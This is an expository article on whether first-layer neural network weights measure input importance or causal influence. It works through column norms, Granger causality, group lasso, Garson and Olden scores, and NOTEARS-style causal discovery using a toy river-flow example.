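# Do First-Layer Weights Show Which Inputs Influence a Neural Network's Predictions?

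## The first layer of a network and three meanings of influence

Feature importance is the study of how much each input to a predictive model matters. A neural network turns its inputs into a prediction by multiplying them by adjustable numbers, called weights, and passing the results through one or more layers of simple units. The first-layer weights multiply the inputs themselves. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these weights, so many researchers use their size to measure importance. Some go further and use the pattern of zero and non-zero weights to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

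A recent example is *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026), which presents a method for tracing faults in a system with many sensors. The method needs a graph of which sensors influence which others. When no graph is available, it fits a network for each sensor and takes the graph's arrows from the first layer alone, on the grounds that this layer maps past inputs directly to the target. This justification is not quite right, because the first layer maps the inputs to hidden units, and further weights connect those units to the target.

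Suppose a hydrologist has a trained network that forecasts tomorrow's flow in a small river from today's rainfall at a station in the valley and today's reading from a gauge on a neighbouring stream that never joins the river. She wants to know which input drives the forecast, and perhaps also which drives the river. Working systems have many more inputs, which commonly include stream measurements. Feng, Fang and Shen (2019), in *Enhancing streamflow forecast and extracting insights using long-short term memory networks*, added recent flow measurements to the inputs of a river-flow network and raised its median accuracy across the continental study area to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

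### From the inputs to a column norm

Write the inputs as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A feed-forward network with one hidden layer computes its prediction f(x) in two steps:

h = σ(Wx + b)

f(x) = v·h

W is a table of first-layer weights with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. The list b holds a constant for each hidden unit. The activation function σ is a fixed curve that bends each unit's total; the sigmoid, for instance, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output weights v then combine the hidden values h into a single prediction. For hidden unit k the first step reads

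h_k = σ(W_k1 x₁ + W_k2 x₂ + … + W_kn xₙ + b_k).

The input x_j appears in this expression only multiplied by W_kj. Across all the hidden units, the weights leaving input j are W_1j, W_2j and so on, which make up column j of the table. x_j can affect the output only through these weights.

The column norm boils that column down to one score. It is the column's length:

c_j = √(W_1j² + W_2j² + …)

Suppose the hydrologist's network has two hidden units, with weights chosen for easy arithmetic. The rainfall column is (0.4, −0.3) and the gauge column is (3, 4). Their norms are 0.5 and 5, so by this score the gauge matters ten times as much as rainfall.

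Time-series forecasters usually use several past values, or lags, of each series, so each series has one column of weights per lag. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, pool those columns, so a series with five lags feeding ten hidden units has fifty weights under the square root.

### Three claims behind one word

"The gauge influences the flow" could be a claim about the network as a mathematical function. The function f has a functional dependence on x_j if two inputs that differ only in x_j can give different outputs. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define the opposite case: f does not depend on x_j if some function g of the remaining inputs satisfies f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) everywhere, where x₋ⱼ means all the inputs except x_j. They also define weaker versions, in which the output stays flat only in a neighbourhood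 of one input, or has a slope of zero at a single point. Independence everywhere implies the weaker conditions, but we can infer very little about the rest of the function from a zero slope at one point.

This definition does not involve data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two inputs are equal in every observed case. The second input then predicts the output perfectly, but f does not depend on it.

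The direct way to look for functional dependence is an input intervention, which means setting, shuffling or masking one input to the trained network and recording the change in its output or error. The network's inputs do cause its output, but Janzing and colleagues stress that this doesn't show what causes what outside the computer. They use separate symbols for the true features of an object and the numbers entered into the algorithm. For example, entering a higher rainfall figure into a forecaster can change its forecast, but it doesn't change how much rain fell.

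A different claim is that one series helps forecast another. The economist Clive Granger proposed this as a testable definition of causality in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969). Y is a Granger cause of X if the best forecast of X using all available past information has a smaller error variance than the best forecast using the same information without Y's past. Granger first stated the definition for all the information in the universe, conceded that this was "completely unreal", and fell back on a chosen set of series. Whether Y counts as a cause of X therefore depends on which series are included. He warned that leaving out a series that drives both X and Y could produce "spurious causality" between them.

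For linear models, the forecasting test and the weights agree. If each series really is a weighted sum of past values plus noise, then Y Granger-causes X exactly when at least one coefficient on Y's past is non-zero (Elvira, 2026, *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*). Tank and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks by analogy, replacing the coefficient with a whole column of first-layer weights. Most of the dispute is about how well that analogy holds.

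Later work has also widened the definition. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) defines X as a Granger cause of Y if the next value of Y depends on the past of X even after accounting for the past of everything else. This includes series that affect only the spread of Y, not its average. A network trained on squared error estimates the average, so it could miss such a cause even if it is trained well.

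The remaining claim is the one most people have in mind when they hear the word "cause": if somebody changed this quantity, would the outcome change? The usual formal tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable arises from its direct causes and some independent noise. Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024), in *DAGMA-DCE*, write each equation as an assignment,

x_j := f_j(direct causes of x_j, noise_j),

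with the sign := to mark that the right-hand side produces the left. An intervention in the world replaces one of these equations, for instance with a constant, and leaves the others standing. Elvira treats each equation as an autonomous mechanism for this reason. Without that assumption, nobody could work out the result of tampering with one part from knowledge of the rest.

Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, adapt this to time series. They force one series to take a chosen value at time t and define the average causal effect as the expected value of another series some steps later. Comparing that expected value under two forced values shows how much the choice matters. Granger's test instead compares two forecasts of an undisturbed system, and both Elvira and *Granger Causality in Extremes* state explicitly that passing it does not amount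 to causation in the interventional sense.

### A river on which the three claims disagree

A toy version of the hydrologist's river shows how far apart the answers can be. Let R be rain in the valley, which reaches the river within hours. Let M be rain in the hills, which no station records. Hill rain reaches the neighbouring stream on the same day and the river a day later. Write G for the gauge reading on the neighbouring stream, F for the flow of the river, and N for random disturbances at the gauge. The structural equations are:

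G(today) := M(today) + N(today)

F(tomorrow) := R(tomorrow) + M(today)

We measure every quantity as a deviation from its average. We also assume that R, M and N each have variance 1, are independent of one another, and take independent values from day to day.

Without the gauge, past flow and past valley rain do not help predict tomorrow's flow, because tomorrow's valley rain and today's hill rain are both unrelated to anything on record. The error variance of the forecast is therefore 1 + 1 = 2. With the gauge, the best guess at today's hill rain is half the gauge reading. This leaves a variance of one half for the hill rain and reduces the forecast's error variance to 1.5, so the gauge reading is a Granger cause of the flow. Diverting the neighbouring stream into a pipe, so that its gauge reads a constant, would replace the equation for G. The river's flow would not change, because the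 equation for F does not contain G.

The answers are reversed for valley rain. Today's reading doesn't improve the forecast of tomorrow's flow. The error variance is 1.5 with or without it, so valley rain is not a Granger cause. Yet an extra unit of rain in the valley adds a unit of water to the river on the same day, and the daily record is too coarse to show the delay. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives nearly this case as a limitation of the method, with rain that runs off a small watershed within a few hours and observations that arrive once a day. Eichler and Didelez assume there are no effects within a single time step, so their definition would need hourly data here too.

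Training the network on a finite record without a special penalty will almost never leave a column of weights at exactly zero. With the columns given earlier and a sigmoid activation, the trained network's output generally responds to both inputs. So the network depends functionally on valley rain, which is useless for this forecast, and on the gauge, which has no effect on the river.

Measuring more variables would solve part of this problem. If someone put a rain station in the hills, M would join the set of series, the error variance would fall to 1, and the gauge would no longer improve the prediction. The gauge would stop being a Granger cause although nothing about the river had changed. Similarly, in Elvira's own example, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and an analyst who records only the latter two may find a link between them that no mechanism supports.

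### Two gaps

Going from a large column norm to a statement about the river takes two inferences, first from the weights to the network's function and then from the function to the river. The first inference can fail because the column norm uses only W, while f also contains v and σ, so the score leaves out whatever they do to the signal after the first layer. Waxman and colleagues prove that a first-layer norm and a norm of the function's derivatives can differ by any amount.

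The other gap lies between the network's function and the world. Someone who knows f perfectly still knows only a fitted formula. Inferring a Granger cause from it requires f to be close to the best available forecast, and predicting the effect of an intervention also requires assumptions about what else drives the system. Raskutti and colleagues work out demanding conditions under which different kinds of irrelevance coincide. To show that functional irrelevance matches statistical irrelevance (the input adds no information about the outcome once the other inputs are known), their proof assumes that the outcome is an exact function of the inputs, with no noise, and that the other inputs never fully determine the one in question. A statistical association matches a causal effect if somebody has randomised the input, but rain gauge readings are not randomised.

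### Penalties, derivatives and scores

Three tools recur in work on these gaps. Group lasso is a training penalty that makes zero columns common. Training minimises the forecast error plus an extra charge:

sum of squared errors + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to the length of each column, the weights in a column tend to become zero together or not at all. Tank and colleagues use an algorithm that alternates ordinary training steps with a shrinking step, which shortens every column by a fixed amount and sets any column shorter than that amount to exactly zero. If the amount were 1, the hydrologist's gauge column would shrink from length 5 to length 4 without changing direction, and the rainfall column, with length 0.5, would become zero. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same routine of shrinking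 the input-layer weights during training and then estimating the Granger links from the weights that remain.

The input-output Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input, that is, the rate at which each output changes as one input moves slightly and the rest stay put. For the network above, the entry for input j is

∂f/∂x_j = v₁ σ′(z₁) W_1j + v₂ σ′(z₂) W_2j + …

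where z_k is the total arriving at hidden unit k and σ′ is the slope of the activation curve there. The first-layer weights are in the formula, but so are the output weights and the slopes, and the terms carry signs. Suppose the output weights are v = (4, −3), and take an input at which both hidden units have the same slope s. The derivative for rainfall is 4(0.4)s − 3(−0.3)s = 2.5s. For the gauge it is 4(3)s − 3(4)s = 0. The input with ten times the column norm has, at that point, no effect on the output at all. Elsewhere the two slopes differ and the gauge matters again, which is why people who use Jacobians usually average them over many inputs. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) builds its graphs this way, from the derivatives of a trained forecaster, with the caveat that such a graph "does not by itself establish interventional causality".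 A derivative helps with the gap between weights and function and does nothing for the gap between function and world.

Researchers test such scores on systems whose true links they already know, often simulations, and check whether true links rank above false ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the share of top-ranked links that are true, moving down the ranking. Guessing gives roughly the share of true links among all candidates.

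AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions when true links are rare. Among 100 series there are 9,900 possible directed links. Suppose 99 of them are real, and a cut-off keeps 90 of those along with 5% of the false ones, or about 490. These rates correspond to an excellent AUROC, but fewer than one in six links in the resulting graph would be correct, which lowers the AUPRC.

Tank and colleagues compute AUROC by training at many values of λ and discarding, at each value, the links whose column norm is exactly zero. A link ranks highly if its column norm stays nonzero under a heavy penalty, however large or small that norm is. A high AUROC from this procedure is therefore evidence about which columns reach zero first, and doesn't support the claim that a column with norm 5 matters more than one with norm 4.

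## How weights are turned into importance scores and causal graphs

The column norm is one of several scores that researchers compute from a table of weights. An even simpler one adds up the sizes of all the weights leaving input j and ignores their signs:

S_j = |W_1j| + |W_2j| + …

The column norm squares the weights before adding them, which favours an input with one large weight over an input with several medium ones. For example, a column of (3, 2) has a sum of 5 and a norm of about 3.6, while a column of (4, 0) has a sum of 4 and a norm of 4. Both scores use only first-layer weights. Two older scores, still used in chemistry and medicine, also use the output weights.

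### Garson's and Olden's scores

RDocumentation, a website with manuals for the statistical language R, traces the older of the two to a 1991 article by G. D. Garson, *Interpreting neural network connection weights*. Garson's algorithm works out how much of each hidden unit "belongs" to each input. It multiplies the size of every weight entering unit k by the size of the unit's output weight v_k, then divides by the total of these products for that unit:

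share_kj = |W_kj v_k| / (|W_k1 v_k| + … + |W_kn v_k|)

Input j's score is the sum of its shares over all hidden units, rescaled so that all inputs' scores add up to 100%. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, which applies the algorithm to patient data, gives the usual rationale that inputs with larger connection weights matter more because those weights transfer a stronger signal.

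The output weight v_k appears in every term of this formula's numerator and denominator, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* prints the full formula and then the simplified one, which contains no output weights. Scores from this version therefore depend only on the first layer, even though the full formula appears to cover the whole network. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* prints a different version under the same name. It multiplies each first-layer share by |v_k|, so that hidden units with large output weights count for more.

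Olden's connection-weight score keeps the signs:

O_j = W_1j v_1 + W_2j v_2 + …

An input that raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another can therefore get a score near zero. If the activation function were a straight line with slope 1, O_j would equal the coefficient of input j in a linear regression. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes this comparison for chemists who are used to such coefficients. With a curved activation function, Olden's score is the derivative from the previous section with every slope set to 1.

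Suppose the hydrologist adds today's air temperature as a third input, trains her network again and gets these weights:

| | Gauge | Temperature | Rainfall | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

The weights entering unit 1 have a total size of 10, so the gauge has a 50% share of it, temperature 40% and rainfall 10%. The weights entering unit 2 have a total size of 2, which the gauge and rainfall split evenly. The scores come out as follows:

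| Score | Gauge | Temperature | Rainfall | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 4 | 2 | gauge, temperature, rainfall |
| Column norm | 5.1 | 4 | 1.4 | gauge, temperature, rainfall |
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 50% | 20% | 30% | gauge, rainfall, temperature |
| Garson, shares multiplied by output weight | 50% | 7% | 43% | gauge, rainfall, temperature |
| Olden | 0 | 4 | 6 | rainfall, temperature, gauge |

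Garson's algorithm moves rainfall above temperature because it scales the weights into each hidden unit to total 100%, however small they are. Rainfall's half share of unit 2 then counts for more than temperature's tenth of unit 1, even though temperature has the larger raw weight. Olden's score completely reverses the ranking by absolute weights. The gauge's contributions of +5 through unit 1 and −5 through unit 2 cancel, while rainfall's negative weight into unit 2 is multiplied by a negative output weight, which adds 5 to its score.

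Small differences in the formula can also change which input ranks first. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* prints the second version of Garson's formula without the absolute-value bars around the output weight, perhaps by mistake. As printed, the formula would give rainfall 60%, the gauge 50% and temperature −10%. Anyone who reports "Garson importance" should therefore say which formula the software used.

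The two scores also differ in which networks they can handle. According to the manual on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, its Garson function works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extends Garson's method to two hidden layers and includes the code. Olden's products extend easily to longer chains of weights, and the R Project's *olden {NeuralNetTools}* accepts any number of hidden layers. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses Olden's products to rank genes by their contribution to a blood-pressure prediction, but notes that no importance method for neural networks is a gold standard.

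Garson's algorithm is still used, although *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) found it the least accurate of the methods tested on simulated data. In March 2026 RDocumentation listed 4,867 monthly downloads for the R package that computes both scores. A typical recent use is *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, which estimates the concentrations of two similar chemicals from two peaks in an electrical current. For each chemical, Garson's algorithm ranked the chemical's own peak first. A chemist would expect this, so the result is mildly reassuring, but the case is very easy because it has two inputs and a known answer.

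### One network for each series

All of these scores rank the inputs to a single prediction. Building a graph of Granger causes means determining, for every pair of series, whether one helps predict the other. Tank and colleagues explain why a single network that forecasts every series at once can't be used to do this.

Suppose one network forecasts both tomorrow's river flow and tomorrow's reading on the neighbouring stream, and today's air temperature helps predict the stream but not the river. The temperature column of the first-layer weights cannot be zero, because the stream forecast needs temperature. The network has to keep temperature out of the river forecast in a later layer, for instance by giving the hidden units that use temperature an output weight of zero for the river. No condition on the temperature column alone can therefore remove the arrow from temperature to the river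 and keep the arrow to the stream. A joint network also makes every target use the same number of lags, although one series may respond within a day and another within a week.

Their solution is to train a separate network for each target series. They call the feed-forward version a cMLP, short for component-wise multilayer perceptron. Each network has its own group lasso penalty, with one group for each input series. With 20 series, five lags and ten hidden units, there would be 20 networks, each with 20 groups of 50 weights. That makes 400 groups, one for each possible arrow, including arrows from a series to itself. A group of zeros means no arrow. (A network can also ignore a series by making non-zero weights cancel, which the penalty discourages.)

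This group lasso either keeps or removes a series as a whole. To find out how far back a series matters, Tank and colleagues replace it with a hierarchical penalty made of nested groups. With three lags, the charge for one series is

‖(W¹, W², W³)‖ + ‖(W², W³)‖ + ‖W³‖

Here W¹ is the column of first-layer weights that leaves the series at lag 1, and so on, and the double bars stand for the length of the columns put end to end. The plain group lasso charges only the first term. In the hierarchical version the weights at lag 3 appear in all three terms and the weights at lag 1 in only one, so older lags cost more. The shrinking step now runs through the groups from the smallest to the largest. Take a network with one hidden unit, where a series has weights 1.5, 3 and 0.8 at lags 1, 2 and 3, and let each shrink remove a length of 1:

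1. The group with lag 3 alone has length 0.8, which is less than 1, so it becomes 0.
2. The group with lags 2 and 3 is now (3, 0). It shrinks to (2, 0).
3. The whole group is now (1.5, 2, 0), with length 2.5. It shrinks to length 1.5, which gives (0.9, 1.2, 0).

The series stays in the model with two lags. Repeating this over training produces a cut-off for each series, with non-zero weights up to some lag and zeros beyond it. Researchers can then start with a generous number of lags and let the penalty remove the excess. But because the penalty is nested, a series that acts only after three days will also keep non-zero weights at one and two days, so the weights show how far back the network uses the series but not which days matter.

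Tank and colleagues also build a recurrent version, the cLSTM. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a series one time step at a time and carries a memory forward, so the user doesn't have to choose a number of lags. The current inputs feed into three gates, which control what the memory drops, takes in and passes on, and into the update to the memory itself. Each of these four parts has its own table of input weights. The cLSTM stacks the four tables and applies the group lasso to each column, so with ten hidden units every series has a group of 40 weights. If a column is all zeros, that series has no effect on the prediction at any lag. But the weights aren't separated by lag, so the hierarchical penalty can't be used.

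The choice between a cMLP and a cLSTM also affects how much data is left for training. A cMLP with five lags cannot use the first five time points of a recording as targets, while a cLSTM loses only one. The difference is trivial for a long recording, but Tank and colleagues suggest it may help explain the cLSTM's good results on data made of many short recordings, such as gene-expression experiments.

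### Column norms as the entries of a causal graph

In a time series, each arrow in the causal graph points from past to future, but many datasets have no time order. With measurements of eleven proteins in thousands of cells, for example, a network can predict protein A from protein B about as easily as B from A, so a graph drawn from such networks could contain cycles.

Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, deal with this by banning loops during training. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph with arrows in which nobody can follow the arrows back to the starting point. Their method, NOTEARS-MLP, trains one network per variable, with all the other variables as inputs. It then fills a square table, the adjacency matrix A, whose entry A_kj is the strength of the arrow from variable k to variable j. In the theory behind the method, this entry is the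 overall size of the derivative of network j with respect to input k. For neural networks, Zheng and colleagues replace the derivative with the column norm:

A_kj = length of column k in the first layer of network j

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute first-layer weights, under the condition that h(A) = 0, where

h(A) = trace(exp(A∘A)) − d

Here d is the number of variables, A∘A is the table with every entry squared, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. The exponential of a table is the sum of its powers, with the k-th power divided by k! (1 × 2 × … × k). On the diagonal of the k-th power, each loop of k arrows contributes the product of its squared entries. None of these contributions can be negative, so they add up to zero only if there are no loops.

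With two variables, let a be the strength of the arrow from x₁ to x₂ and b the strength of the arrow back. Then h(A) = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. The condition therefore forces at least one of the two columns to be zero, even if each variable helps predict the other. So a zero in this kind of graph can come from the ban on loops rather than from a lack of predictive value. In the cMLP, by contrast, a column becomes zero only when keeping it would reduce the prediction error by less than it adds to the penalty.

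Software approaches the condition gradually. Huawei's *Source code for castle.algorithms.gradient.notears.torch.nonlinear* (2021) adds a penalty on h to the training objective and multiplies part of that penalty by ten whenever a round of training leaves h above a quarter of its previous value. By default, it stops when h falls to 10⁻⁸ or when it reaches a limit on the penalty or the number of rounds. It then computes the column norms and draws an arrow wherever the norm exceeds 0.3. Ant Group's *Source code for openasce.discovery.regression_discovery.notears_mlp* (2023) computes its adjacency matrix from the first layer in the same way.

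Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, replace the loop detector with

h(A) = −log det(sI − A∘A) + d log s

where det is the determinant, I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and s is a positive constant larger than the spectral radius of A∘A (the size of its largest eigenvalue). With s = 1, this divides the contribution of a loop of k arrows by k instead of k!, so long loops remain visible. They show why that matters with a loop of 13 arrows, each of strength 1. The older formula gives it a value of about one billionth, and programs commonly treat anything below a hundred-millionth as zero. A graph with a large and strong loop could pass as loop-free.

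Bello and colleagues also define the entries of A by derivatives, but Waxman and colleagues point out that the nonlinear version of DAGMA uses first-layer norms in practice, as NOTEARS-MLP does. In tests on data from simulated networks, DAGMA recovered the true graph about as well as NOTEARS-MLP and ran three to ten times faster.

Both methods then delete small entries. Waxman and colleagues do this because optimisers rarely satisfy the condition on h exactly and because weak arrows are often false. Bello and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.3 throughout. This makes sense for their linear simulations, where they drew the true coefficients with sizes between 0.5 and 2, so every real effect is larger than 0.3. They kept the same cut-off for neural networks, where an entry is the length of a column of weights and has no true coefficient to match. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed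 cut-off and a fixed λ is suboptimal. They report much better accuracy in some settings after adjusting them, in one case with a cut-off of 0.5. They could measure accuracy because they had simulated the data and knew the true graph, but users with real data don't know it.

NOTEARS-MLP gave mixed results on real data. Zheng and colleagues applied it to 7,466 measurements of proteins and lipids in human immune cells, for which biologists have an agreed network. Of the 13 arrows in the resulting graph, seven match the agreed network, three run in the opposite direction and three have no counterpart. This is better than the linear version of the method did, but any single arrow has about an even chance of being right.

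Both methods are still standard baselines. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) included them among twelve methods in more than 70,000 runs on simulated data.

### Zero columns and larger columns

These procedures depend on whether a column of the first layer is exactly zero, or whether it is larger than another column or some cut-off.

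Tank and colleagues draw their graphs from exact zeros. The shrinking step produces these zeros during training, so the finished network makes its forecasts without the excluded series. NOTEARS-MLP and DAGMA also start from an argument about zeros, but in practice they delete arrows whose column norms are small. If a column has a norm of 0.29, the software deletes the arrow, but the trained network still receives that input and may still respond to it. The graph then describes a slightly different network from the one that fitted the data. Garson's and Olden's scores, and plain rankings by weight, depend entirely on size.

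Researchers currently compare the sizes of weights in medical models. *GRC-ProbNet* (Shah, Todd and colleagues, July 2026) presents a classifier that detects heart disease from CT scans. An earlier model outlines seven structures of the heart, such as the left ventricle and the aorta, and computes 110 features of each structure's shape, texture and position. A small neural network then turns these 770 numbers into a diagnosis. The outlines are often ambiguous, so Shah and colleagues trained five outlining models that differ only in their random starting point and measured the uncertainty in their combined output. This gave seven new features, one for each structure.

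Shah and colleagues looked at the size of the classifier's first-layer weights to find out whether it used the new uncertainty features. These features had an average weight of 0.0929, compared with 0.0683 for all features. They call this "a robust indication" that the classifier had learned to use the uncertainty features, and suggest that these features carry real diagnostic signal.

The seven uncertainty features have weights about 36% larger than average. If the overall average covers all 777 inputs, these features make up 0.9% of the inputs and hold about 1.2% of the total weight. Comparing them with the average feature does not show whether they are better than noise, which was the question. That would require the typical weight of a feature known to be noise, such as a column of random numbers added before training, which Shah and colleagues do not report.

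They also report the classifier's AUROC with and without the new features, which is more direct evidence of whether the features help. The dataset contains only 40 scans, half from healthy people, and they averaged the results over five splits of the data and three random starts. Without uncertainty features, the classifier reached an AUROC of 91.25%. They tried six ways of adding uncertainty, either as one number for the whole heart or as one for each structure. Two raised the AUROC, to 92.71% and 92.92%, one left it unchanged, and three lowered it, in the worst case to 85.83%. The standard deviation across runs was between 8 and 14 percentage points for every version. Some of the uncertainty features may well help, but these differences are too small and noisy to show whether they do, and the weights don't settle it either.

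### Why researchers use the weights anyway

The main attraction of scoring inputs by their first-layer weights is speed. A network with 777 inputs and 100 hidden units has 77,700 first-layer weights, which a computer can add up almost instantly. Shuffling each input in turn and recording the change in error would take 777 extra passes through the whole dataset, and more if the researcher repeats each shuffle to average out chance. Koenen and Wright (2023) say in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that methods like shuffling scale poorly as the number of inputs grows because they evaluate the model repeatedly.

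Scores computed from the weights are also global, meaning that they describe the model's behaviour across all cases. Many popular explanation methods are local and explain a single prediction, such as the diagnosis of one patient. Koenen and Wright illustrate the difference with linear regression, where an input's coefficient is global and that coefficient multiplied by one patient's value is local. Doctors and chemists have interpreted regression coefficients for decades, and a column of weights looks like the nearest equivalent in a neural network.

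The calculation also needs no data, so someone with only the weights file can compute every score in the table above. This is convenient when the training records are confidential medical scans or have been lost.

The column norm also has a technical advantage for people who build causal graphs, who need a measure of dependence that they can penalise at every step of training. It is a simple formula in the weights, and computing it takes no more work for a network with ten layers than for one with two. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that follows every path from input to output, which takes more work as the network gets deeper. They write that with column norms the ban on loops "almost comes for free".

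## What a column of zero weights establishes

The graph-building methods just described omit the arrow from an input when all of its first-layer weights are zero. This is correct as a claim about the network, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose W_kj = 0 for input j and every hidden unit k.

1. The input x_j reaches unit k only as the product W_kj x_j, which is zero for every value of x_j, so changing x_j changes none of the hidden values.
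2. The network computes its output from the hidden values, so the output doesn't change either.

The proof works for any activation function and any number of later layers, provided the inputs enter the network only through the first layer. In a network with skip connections, which carry inputs past the first layer to a later one, x_j could influence the output despite its zero column. For a series with several lags, the columns for all of its lags must be zero. The zeros must also be exact, because a tiny weight multiplied by a large input can still change a hidden unit's value.

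### Weights that cancel

The converse is false: a network can ignore an input completely even though the input's column is far from zero. Suppose two hidden units in the hydrologist's network both multiply the gauge reading G by 5. They also share the same rainfall weight w and the same constant b, but their output weights are 1 and −1. Their joint contribution to the forecast is

σ(5G + wR + b) − σ(5G + wR + b) = 0

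for every gauge reading G and every amount of rain R. A third hidden unit that receives only rainfall can still supply a forecast. The gauge column is then (5, 5, 0), with a norm of √50, or about 7.07, and the gauge has no influence at all. In the first section's example, the gauge's derivative was zero at certain inputs but the gauge mattered elsewhere. Here it matters nowhere.

Tank and colleagues acknowledge this in *Neural Granger Causality* (2018), the journal version of their paper, where they call zero weights "a sufficient but not necessary condition to represent Granger non-causality". Its forerunner, *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2017), also claimed only a sufficient condition. They address the problem with the group lasso penalty, which "acts as a prior" and pushes the network to represent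 an irrelevant series with zeros instead of cancelling weights. As evidence, they point to simulations in which the method recovers the right links.

Cancellation also requires spare hidden units. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It calls such a network irreducible if every hidden unit has a non-zero output weight and at least one non-zero input weight, and if no two units have the same input weights and constant, even after flipping the signs of one unit's input weights and constant. The hydrologist's cancelling network is not irreducible because two of its units are identical. The weights of an irreducible network can be changed without changing its function only by reordering the hidden units or by flipping the signs of a unit's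 input weights, constant and output weight together. Neither change can turn a zero weight into a non-zero one, so an irreducible tanh network's output is unaffected by an input only if that input's column is zero. But researchers usually give their networks more hidden units than the task needs, so they can't assume that a network is irreducible.

### Proposition 1 of NOTEARS-MLP

Zheng and colleagues had a related concern when they designed NOTEARS-MLP, which removes an arrow by forcing a column of weights to zero. Some useful functions that ignore an input might be expressible only with nonzero weights that cancel, and forcing the column to zero would then exclude those functions.

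Their Proposition 1 shows that this can't happen. Fix the shape of the network, meaning its number of layers and units. Let 𝓕 be the set of functions that networks of this shape can compute and that do not depend on x_k. Let 𝓕₀ be the set of functions that networks of the same shape can compute with column k of the first layer equal to zero. The proposition states that

𝓕 = 𝓕₀.

The two-line proof above shows that every function in 𝓕₀ is in 𝓕. Conversely, if a network's output does not depend on x_k, it stays the same when we set x_k to 0. Setting x_k to 0 has the same effect on the hidden units as replacing column k with zeros, so we can zero the column, keep every other weight, and still compute the same function. In the hydrologist's case, both fives become zeros, the two units still cancel each other, and the forecast does not change.

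The members of 𝓕 and 𝓕₀ are functions, not tables of weights. Every function that ignores an input can therefore be written by some network with a zero column, but a network can also ignore the input without having a zero column, as the cancelling network does. Zheng and colleagues blur this distinction in their main text when they write that the zero constraint "precisely identifies the set of MLPs" (feed-forward networks) that ignore the input. The proof in their appendix supports this claim only for functions.

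The same proof provides an exact test for any trained network. The network depends on x_j if and only if setting column j to zero changes the output for at least one possible input. Nobody can try every possible input, and testing a finite number of them can prove that the network depends on x_j but usually can't prove that it doesn't.

### Why a penalty removes cancelling weights

The method behind Proposition 1 also strengthens Tank and colleagues' argument about the penalty. Suppose that a network's output does not depend on x_j, but the column for x_j has a positive norm c_j. Multiplying every weight in the column by 0.99 has the same effect on the hidden units as multiplying x_j by 0.99, so neither the network's output nor its error changes. The group lasso penalty, however, falls by 0.01λc_j. For the gauge column, whose norm is 7.07, this reduces the penalty by about 0.07λ, and shrinking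 the column to zero reduces it by 7.07λ.

Some arbitrarily small change to the weights of such a network always lowers the training objective, so the network can't be even a local minimum. At any minimum of the penalised objective, then, a column is zero if and only if the network ignores the corresponding input. The argument also covers Zheng and colleagues' penalty on the absolute weights, since shrinking a column never creates a loop in the graph.

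This applies only if training reaches a minimum, and whether it gets all the way there depends on the optimiser. *Neural Granger Causality* compares the shrinking step with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step size for each weight. Adam is faster, but unlike the shrinking step it needs a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. The two gave similar AUROC scores in the paper's one comparison. Dinh and Ho used Adam in their experiments with tanh networks and treated any column shorter than 0.001 as zero. As with the cut-off in NOTEARS-MLP, the two-line proof does not apply to such an input until someone sets its column to exactly zero.

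### When training finds the right zeros

Even at a perfect minimum, a zero column only describes the network. The penalty may have priced out an input that really does help. The river from the first section shows how. Use the simplest possible forecaster, which multiplies today's gauge reading G by one weight w and has no other input. With the variances given there, its average squared error in forecasting tomorrow's flow F, plus the penalty, is

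2 − 2w + 2w² + λ|w|.

Without a penalty, the best weight is 0.5 and the error is 1.5, as before. With λ = 1, the best weight falls to 0.25 and the error rises to 1.625. From λ = 2 upwards, the best weight is exactly zero. The gauge is still a Granger cause of the flow, but any nonzero weight would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. A finite record can cause the opposite mistake, because a useless input will usually match the outcome slightly by chance and may get a small weight.

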